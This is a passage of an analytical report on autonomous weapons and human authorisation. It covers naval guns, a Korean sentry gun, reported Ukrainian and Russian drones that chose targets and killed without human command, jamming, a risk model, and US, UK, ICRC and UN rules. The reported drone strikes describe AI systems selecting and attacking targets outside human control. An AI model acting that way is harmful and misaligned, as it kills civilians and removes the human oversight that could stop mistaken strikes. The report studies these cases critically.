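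Stories about officers who doubted the machine have their own bias, because people remember the ones who were right. An operator who wrongly refuses to fire at a real missile may cause deaths that an inquiry attributes to the enemy. When operators block a justified shot by mistake, there would usually be no accident to investigate.

Secrecy also limits the evidence. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified, and the Navy redacted many of its conclusions about the Gettysburg. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary on the F/A-18. The UK Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* describes a similar delay after a US A-10 aircraft attacked a British vehicle in March 2003, killing one soldier. The US released a heavily redacted report in September 2005.

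A fairer test would use a log of every shot that a weapon proposed, including those that operators refused or allowed to expire, and a later check of what each target was. Exercises can provide some of this information without a fatal accident. Patriot's operational tests revealed problems with classifying targets before 2003, but Hawley found that operators' training did not reflect the results.

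## Weapons in use that fire without approval of each shot

For decades, armed forces have used weapons that fire without a human command for each shot, mostly to defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. In Ukraine, both sides are now testing drones that select ground targets by themselves. These weapons show what happens when designers remove the human command or move it earlier, although there is much less public evidence about the drones than about the weapons on ships.

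### Defending a ship in seconds

Phalanx is a 20 mm rotary gun with its own radar, fitted to many warships as a last defence. In automatic mode it searches for objects, identifies threats, fires and corrects its aim without a command for each target. Aegis, the system aboard the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, can do the same with longer-range missiles in the AUTO-SPECIAL mode described earlier.

Navies accept automatic fire because there is so little time to stop an incoming missile. The curve of the Earth hides a missile flying five metres above the waves from a radar 20 metres up until the missile is about 28 kilometres away. It covers that distance in about 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, or about 30 seconds at 900 metres per second. Phalanx hits targets only in roughly the last 1.5 kilometres, which leaves about five seconds to hit the slower missile and less than two to hit the faster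 one.

Nobody can usefully approve or veto a shot in two seconds. The crew's main decision is whether to switch automatic mode on, so other limits have to provide most of the protection:

- **The target class is narrow.** Phalanx treats an object as a threat if it is fast and heading for the ship. At sea, few things other than missiles and attacking aircraft fit that description.
- **The area is small.** The gun protects a zone a few kilometres across. Land-based versions guard fixed sites, where crews can learn the local flight paths and block fire in certain directions.
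- **The crew is present.** Sailors know which friendly aircraft are due, can switch the gun off and will be among the first to suffer if it fails.

These limits do not prevent every error. In February 1991 the battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses radar, during an Iraqi missile attack. A Phalanx in automatic mode on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri. In June 1996 a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down a US aircraft that was towing a practice target. The crew ejected safely. Investigators found that an officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was clear of the gun's engagement envelope.

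Supervised automatic fire is a reasonable way to defend warships against missiles, because a missile that gets through could kill dozens of sailors. However, Phalanx has had few known accidents partly because warships seldom come under missile attack. Its record is also weak evidence about weapons that have to tell a soldier from a farmer.

### A sentry gun with a disputed operator

South Korea's SGR-A1 is a fixed gun that targets people. Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed it to guard the Demilitarized Zone between South and North Korea, and prototypes appeared in 2006. Its sensors can reportedly detect a person about four kilometres away by day and two by night, while its weapons have a range of about 3.2 kilometres. At night the gun can therefore shoot further than its sensors can detect a person, so its safe firing range has to be shorter than its maximum range.

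The gun's software treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy and prompts them for an access code. If the person does not supply it, the gun can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use live ammunition. The site is fixed and the target class looks narrow, but it includes defectors, lost civilians and soldiers trying to surrender. A person may fail to give the code because they did not hear the prompt or do not know the answer, so failing to give it is poor evidence that they are hostile.

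Public accounts conflict on whether a human must give the command to fire. A 2008 report from California Polytechnic State University said the weapon could be fired manually by a soldier or "by the robot in fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". In 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman replied that the robots could watch an area automatically but could not automatically fire at what they detected.

Both statements could be accurate if, for example, the gun had an automatic mode that the manufacturer later disabled. Outsiders cannot easily check, because South Korea keeps even the number of deployed guns secret. A gun that needs an operator's approval to fire looks the same as one that doesn't, and a demonstration shows only the setting used that day. An inspector would need to examine the firing circuit, the installed software and a log of mode changes. The operator's role would be easier to verify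 if it depended on a physical switch in the firing circuit rather than a software setting.

### The test near Bakhmut

New Scientist reported on 10 June 2026 that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a Ukrainian test about two years earlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's notice *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) attributes the claim to a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry. That figure is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center. He said his present company was not involved but that he had first-hand information, according to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*.

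By Kokhanovskyy's account in SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a preset area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. After about ten minutes they switched to a "Terminator mode", in which onboard AI found and attacked targets. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. The drones had no radio link and sent no video.

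Operators then sent piloted drones to inspect the area and found what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Investigators concluded that the autonomous drones were responsible, although no footage showed the strikes. Kokhanovskyy described the test as a one-off. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence did not comment.

On this account, the humans chose an area and a time, and the software determined what counted as a target. Their knowledge of the area was at least ten minutes old when the attack began, and a person walking at five kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in that time. A medic, a prisoner or a Ukrainian patrol could have entered the area after launch, and nobody could have called the drones back.

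The evidence for all this is one man's statement. Kokhanovskyy told SOFX's source that he would "love to operate without" Ukraine's restriction on autonomous strikes, so he has a commercial reason to present the technology as proven. But a Ukrainian manufacturer gains little from embarrassing his own government. The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test around mid-2024, while SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which fits 2023 better. If "a couple" means two, and a separate drone hit each victim and the truck, seven of the ten drones are unaccounted for.

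Some later reports made the claim sound firmer than it was. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presented it as a manufacturer's assertion, but Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) said the manufacturer had "confirmed" the deaths and changed "a couple" to two. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated database entry from the day after the original report, called the incident the "first confirmed instance" of such deaths in combat. The claim in all these reports comes from Kokhanovskyy, so they do not corroborate one another.

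### The Zaporizhzhia strike

There is much better evidence that the second event took place. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded at or near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. That day, *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026) reported an initial official count of two dead and nine injured. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names three people who died: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

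The claim that the drone selected its own target comes from Ukrainian officials, investigators and drone experts, whose findings The New York Times published on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their reasons:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside the drones.
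- The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted. It held images of the terrain and code listing the types of object that the drone could recognise and attack.

The code is the most important evidence. The minicomputer could have been used only for navigation, and Ukrainian intelligence has found the same model in a Russian cruise missile. Missing antennas and radio silence would also fit a drone steered through an optical fibre, a common type in this war, although Meduza mentions no fibre in the wreckage. The newspaper's reporters photographed modules from two other drones, and The Insider reports that Nvidia recognised its product in the photographs. This confirms the hardware but not how the software behaved. Neither outlet gives a Russian account of the strike.

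According to the Ukrainian findings, an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was to pick the final target, probably a propane tank. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that operators programmed the drone to destroy the tanks. The accounts differ slightly on whether a person chose tanks for this flight or the software had simply learned to look for them. In either case, humans chose the site and probably the class of object, and the software was to choose the individual tank.

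The drone never reached a tank. The Insider reports that it failed to get around a building and exploded nearby, while Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that it hit a wall and its debris killed the three people. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The failure was closer to an out-of-range release, because the building blocked the drone's path, putting the target outside the engagement envelope. These reports do not suggest that the software mistook a person for a tank.

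The building would still have been in the weapon's path if a human had approved the tank as a target. A pilot with live video might have steered around it or turned away, so continuous human control could have helped more than one extra approval. If the station had no military use, the operator had already chosen an unlawful target before launch. Requiring authorisation does not protect civilians from an operator who is willing to attack them. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) similarly describes governments' deliberate use of such weapons against civilians as the gravest danger.

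### How jamming moves the decision

A piloted drone sends video to its operator and receives steering commands. A jammer near the target drowns these signals in radio noise, often in the last few hundred metres of the flight. A drone that needs human steering until impact will then probably miss. Designers can let the operator lock the drone onto a target while the link still works, or load all its instructions before launch.

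| Last human decision | What the human chooses | What is left to the machine | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before impact | One object, with a chance to turn away | Flight stability | Piloted drone with a working link |
| Target lock | One object on live video | Following that object | Machine vision in the final stage |
| Launch towards a site | A place, and perhaps a type of object | Picking the object | Zaporizhzhia, on Ukraine's account |
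| Launch into an area | An area and a time | Deciding what is a target | Bakhmut, on Kokhanovskyy's account |

According to Meduza, Russia and Ukraine have used machine vision at scale only after an operator has chosen the target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once a drone is jammed, only choices made before launch matter. That is true of a drone that flies without a link from the start, but with a target lock, the operator makes the decisive choice in flight, seconds before the jamming takes effect.

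After the drone locks on, the software may still switch to another vehicle, or a child may walk up to the intended target. But if the drone locks on from 200 metres away and flies at 20 metres per second, there are only ten seconds in which either can happen.

A simple formula shows how quickly the risk grows when a permission covers a wider area or a longer time:

m = q × A × (ρ + r × T)

Here m is the average number of civilian vehicles that the software would mistake for targets. A is the area in square kilometres and T is the time in hours. ρ is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre at the start, r is the number that arrive per square kilometre each hour, and q is the chance that the software mistakes any one of them for a target. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 1 − e^(−m).

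Suppose ρ is 2, r is 4 and q is 2%, all invented figures. The last row uses the earlier two-hour permission for a whole valley, with an assumed area of ten square kilometres.

| Permission | Area | Time | Average false targets | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock on one vehicle | 30 m × 30 m | 10 seconds | 0.00004 | About 1 in 28,000 |
| Search a small area | 1 km² | 10 minutes | 0.05 | 5% |
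| Search the valley | 10 km² | 2 hours | 2 | 86% |

The classifier is equally accurate in all three rows, but the valley permission is far more dangerous because the software examines about 100 civilian vehicles there, compared with fewer than three in the small area. The first row leaves out the risk that the lock shifts to another object, so the true figure would be higher. The formula also assumes that the drone inspects everything in its area and that a mistake does not end the mission. A drone with one warhead can make only one wrong strike, but if the valley holds two real launchers and two vehicles the software would mistake for launchers, the first strike has about an even chance of hitting the wrong kind.

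An expiry time limits T and a geographical boundary limits A, but neither can prevent an attack on somebody who enters the area a minute after launch.

### The military case and the safety reply

If every drone must hold fire when its link fails, an enemy can defend itself by jamming the link. In the earlier model of 1,000 proposed shots, requiring authorisation would block about 794 of the 980 proper shots if the link were down 80% of the time. An army that depends on drones to stop an advance could then lose soldiers and territory. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* describes the issue as a balance between survival, autonomy and ethics in a country at war.

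Small Wars Journal's August article lists speed, scale and survivability as the advantages that armed forces will emphasise. The battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that Kokhanovskyy is building illustrates scale. It currently requires a human at the last step, and if one person needs five seconds to approve each interception, approving all 64 takes more than five minutes. An attack drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 16 kilometres in that time. Survivability includes the crew's survival, because operators who must transmit until impact can reveal their position, while those who launch an autonomous drone can leave at once.

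These are serious arguments, but they support some kinds of autonomy much better than others. Jamming justifies software that can follow a target without a link. It is a weaker reason to let the software choose the target, because an operator can often do that before the link fails. The propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia were presumably not moving, so an operator could have marked one on an image before launch. Keeping the choice with a human is hardest when the target moves and jamming begins before the operator can find it. Commanders then have to hold fire or accept the risk of letting the software choose.

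The need for speed also depends on the task. A crew defending a ship may have seconds, but an attacker searching for a parked truck usually has longer. Interceptors that attack uncrewed drones in the air are more like Phalanx than like the Bakhmut test, because nobody is aboard the target. Falling debris could still injure people, and an interceptor could hit a crewed aircraft misidentified as a drone.

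Large numbers also bring back the risk of faults shared across a fleet. Some of the crew's safety comes from shifting risk to anyone else in the area, who loses the chance that an operator will notice them. Small Wars Journal adds that opposing autonomous forces could escalate a fight faster than people can intervene, which it compares to a "flash crash". That seems a greater concern in a tense stand-off than in a war already under way.

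Ukraine's rules require human verification before any strike, according to SOFX. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* reports that military officials say people still decide on lethal force, while developers warn that autonomous weapons are getting closer. Yet Meduza reports that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. As with the SGR-A1, the stated human role may not apply to every mode or test.

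### What the field evidence lacks

Nobody has published a count of all autonomous engagements. Ukraine told The New York Times that Russia had been testing these drones in waves in Zaporizhzhia since May, but public accounts do not give the number of drones flown, what target each one selected or how many missed. No deaths have been reported from the Ukrainian tests in Crimea, which is weak evidence that there were none. Without the total number of flights, three deaths could have resulted from a handful of flights or from hundreds.

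The available cases are also probably not typical. A drone that kills civilians in a city attracts rescuers, police and journalists, while one that kills somebody in a trench may leave no witness. Investigators learn most from drones that fail to explode, because the computer survives.

Victims can also be hard to identify. The dead in Zaporizhzhia have been named, but nobody has publicly identified the soldiers reportedly killed near Bakhmut, and the only people known to have inspected the scene were on the side that launched the drones. According to Small Wars Journal, weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. Designers could store a record on the drone, but the explosion may destroy it, and an enemy who recovers the drone can study its software, as Ukrainian investigators did. Governments also don't always record harm when they could. *Autonomous military targeting*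 (Overton, 2026) criticises the UK Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm.

The evidence also lacks a comparison with human-approved strikes, which cannot be assumed to be safe. In 2025 the UN commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian operators using drones with cameras had deliberately attacked civilians in the Kherson region. A fair comparison would need autonomous and human-approved strikes on similar targets, in similar places and under similar jamming. If 2% of one group and 4% of the other hit wrong targets, researchers would need about 1,140 strikes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

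## Government rules on human authorisation

Governments have had to write their rules without such a comparison. No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the main US policy does not require a human to command each shot.

People give three kinds of reasons for wanting a human to decide. The safety reason is that a human command will prevent unintended harm, such as a missile hitting a timber lorry. The legal reason is that the laws of war place duties on people, who must distinguish soldiers from civilians and answer for their decisions. The moral reason is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Once machines make few enough mistakes, a government could drop the requirement for a human command if its only reason was safety, but not if it had moral reasons.

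### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is largely a safety rule. One of its stated purposes is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Unintended engagements include unacceptable collateral damage. Failures include software faults, human error, poor interaction between people and machines, jamming and decoys.

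The directive also defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. Officials need not seek the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The same trade-off appeared in the model of 1,000 proposed shots, where authorisation prevented wrong releases but also withheld proper shots. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level.

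The central requirement of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. According to the Congressional Research Service, they can exercise this judgment in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without having to control it manually. A US government paper from August 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A commander who checks a valley for civilian traffic and then sends an autonomous aircraft there might therefore meet the standard without seeing any of the targets it attacks.

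There is a good safety argument for flexibility, since a ship's gun with two seconds to fire cannot follow the same procedure as an aircraft watching a road. But officials have to decide what "appropriate" means for each weapon, so engineers cannot test a weapon against that word, whereas a computer can check every condition in the release rule.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive sorts weapons mainly by whether an operator selects the target. The table applies the directive's categories to the armed aircraft and three other illustrative weapons.

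| Weapon | Must an operator select the target first? | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that can attack only a launcher the operator has picked | Yes | No |
| Aircraft that attacks a launcher unless the operator vetoes it | No | Yes |
| Aircraft that searches a valley for any launcher | No | Yes |
| Supervised gun defending a crewed ship against a sudden missile attack | No | No |
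| Supervised gun defending an uncrewed patrol boat against enemy equipment | No | No |
| Autonomous jammer that disables enemy equipment without lethal force | No | No |

Only the aircraft limited to the operator's chosen launcher has a human in the loop, and the directive does not require programmes to build that one. A programme for either of the other two aircraft needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The Congressional Research Service therefore states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any.

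The directive is stricter about broad permissions than the 2021 guide. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a general class or type of target does not qualify. The two-hour permission to attack any launcher in the valley would therefore make the aircraft autonomous under the directive, although that permission would satisfy the guide's precept on consent.

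The boundary is still unclear in some cases. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not specify whether the swarm may then track down and attack the tanks one by one.

Some weapons count as semi-autonomous largely because of how crews use them. Fire-and-forget missiles qualify if tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the chosen targets. The military safety standard ranks such procedures lowest in its order of safety measures. According to Just Security, some weapons capable of full autonomy are semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy. The directive requires senior approval for autonomous weapons that also have a semi-autonomous mode, but whether a mode counts as autonomous depends on how its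 designers intend it to function, which an inspector cannot easily verify.

The exemption for crewed ships and staffed bases fits the experience with Phalanx. It covers only supervised weapons that attack equipment ("materiel") to stop urgent or overwhelming attacks. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify on safety grounds, because it does not require the attack to be urgent and holding fire may mean losing only a machine. Equipment can also have people inside it, as did the aircraft that Patriot crews shot down.

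The directive defines a supervised weapon as one that operators can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a veto has to limit the damage but does not have to prevent the first wrong shot.

### Testing in place of a command

Where the directive does not require a command, it relies on testing, clear controls and review. Programmes must test weapons realistically against an enemy who adapts, look for unexpected behaviour, and test again after changes. Displays should clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director did not have this information in mind when ordering the launchers to "ready".

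A weapon must also complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or obtain more input from an operator. This rule is the directive's closest equivalent to a range interlock and its clearest requirement for fresh human input, although a weapon can comply by stopping instead.

Before development, the senior reviewers verify that the design accounts for risks to non-targets. Before fielding, they verify that tests have shown the software can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the separate requirement for appropriate human judgment.

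### The 2023 revision

The 2012 version of the directive said that testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. The 2023 version requires these measures to "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapons will do so. The new wording describes testing more accurately, because no number of successful trials can prove that the error rate is zero.

The new standard is also easier to meet, because officials decide how much confidence is sufficient. The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it contains none. The revision was also incomplete, since the section on testing still gives its purpose as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

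Michael Horowitz, who then directed the responsible Pentagon office, said the revision was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). He later co-wrote the study of West Point cadets.

The 2023 text also omits the 2012 text's separate rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets by themselves when communications fail. The rule still follows from the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which may attack only what an operator has selected. But designers no longer have an explicit reminder that it applies when communications fail, which is when breaking it is most tempting.

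### The 2026 memorandum and Congress

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11). It gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update is meant to promote AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This phrase does not imply a human command for each shot, because an aircraft searching a valley on a commander's orders could respect the chain of command and still fire without a further command.

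*Defining Autonomy*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the memorandum also requires controllability. This means that people can monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action, which is closer to a veto than to authorisation.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No updated directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to US policy. If the Pentagon changes it, the defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days and explain why. According to the Congressional Research Service, later acts require yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and notice of any waiver. These laws help Congress see what the Pentagon approves but do not require a human command. Congress was still working on the fiscal 2027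 defence bill in early December, so no provision on human judgment in it had become law.

CSIS wants the update to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. For example, a program on a server could pick 50 vehicles and assign each one to an aircraft. Each aircraft would attack only its assigned vehicle, but no person would have chosen any of the targets. Officials usually apply the existing definition to a drone or missile, so the wider definition would close a gap in the safety review. CSIS is not trying to slow these weapons down, since it favours rapid experiments with autonomy.

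### What AI developers say about reliability

*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that NSPM-11 also orders the government to terminate contracts with companies that try to restrict how it uses their AI, with narrow waivers. Experts told Freedberg that this provision came from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude.

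The dispute, which became public in February 2026, was partly about using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that month that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to power such weapons, and that supplying them would endanger American troops and civilians. He did not oppose the weapons in principle and thought they might become critical to national defence. His objection was only about safety, and it would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.

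Amodei's statement gave no error rates, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would choose a wrong target. It still deserves some weight because suppliers seldom have a commercial reason to understate what their products can do. The administration responded by cancelling Anthropic's federal contracts and calling the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. The government objected to a supplier limiting military use, which has no bearing on whether a model can identify targets correctly.

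OpenAI accepted different terms. Its contract bars the Pentagon from using the company's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 has no general requirement of that kind, so the clause may prohibit very little. OpenAI also said it would supply the models only through the cloud, which is a firmer barrier to using them on a drone that flies without a radio link. A model on a server could still choose targets for other weapons.

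### The British position and the ICRC's proposals

British policy resembles the American standard. In 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervision in real time or limits that people set before the weapon operates, so the policy does not require a human command for each shot. The ministry's reasons were mainly legal and moral, centred on human responsibility and accountability. In UN talks at the time, Britain opposed a new treaty, arguing that existing humanitarian law was sufficient.

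The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes as the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has recommended banning those that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC calls a weapon autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so banning such weapons against people would in effect require a human decision before each attack on a person.

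The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack objects, within limits. These limits correspond closely to the earlier formula for mistaken attacks, m = q × A × (ρ + r × T).

| ICRC limit | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|
| Attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks | Lowers q, the chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target |
| Restrict the area and duration | Lowers A and T |
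| Use the weapon only where civilians are absent | Brings ρ and r, the numbers of civilian vehicles, close to zero |
| Restrict the number of attacks | Caps the harm from a repeated error |
| Keep a human able to supervise, intervene and switch the weapon off | Gives somebody a chance to stop a series of errors |

The ICRC's proposed limits would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, which would have ruled out the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia. But the limits would not require anybody to approve an attack on a battle tank or a radar, so even this demanding proposal is only partly a human-in-the-loop rule.

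The ban on unpredictable weapons has a strong safety rationale, because nobody can write a convincing safety case for a weapon whose effects they cannot predict. The ban on targeting people rests more on morality and law. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), an article on its law and policy blog, renewed the call for that ban on 3 December. The ban also has a safety rationale, because a tank's status as a target usually doesn't change, but a person can surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and a sensor may easily fail to detect this.

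### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. In 2025 its expert group was working on a draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That wording would not have ruled out weapons that fire without a human command for each shot.

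ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the proposal before the November 2026 review conference in Geneva. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting such negotiations.

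The text became weaker over the week. Løvold (2026) describes this in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
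| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference adopted the last version on 21 November. Countries now have until 2028 to work out an instrument, and NPR reports that its rules could be binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". No country took on a new duty to require a human command, so this does not change what weapon designers have to do.

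Most participants probably wanted more. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But a state can support a binding agreement without supporting a requirement for a human command before every shot. Many of the 98 might accept limits like the ICRC's, which would still permit supervised weapons against incoming missiles.

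According to Løvold, Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text, although the specific objections he describes from the final hours are Russian.

The United States also argues against a ban on safety grounds. A US paper from March 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, argued that automating target identification, selection and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. Officials have also said that the country may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do, but this military reason does not show that the weapons are safe.

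The argument about accuracy is sound for some functions. A missile that recognises a radar and steers towards it may well harm fewer bystanders than an unguided bomb. But accurate software can also show an operator its classification and wait for a command to fire. To justify removing that command on safety grounds, a government would have to show that there is no time for it, or that operators' delays and mistaken refusals cause more deaths than their correct refusals prevent. The case is convincing for a warship under missile attack, but no public field evidence establishes it for strikes on the ground.

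Countries that want a binding rule must now persuade Russia and the United States by 2028 or, as Løvold recommends, pursue one outside the convention.
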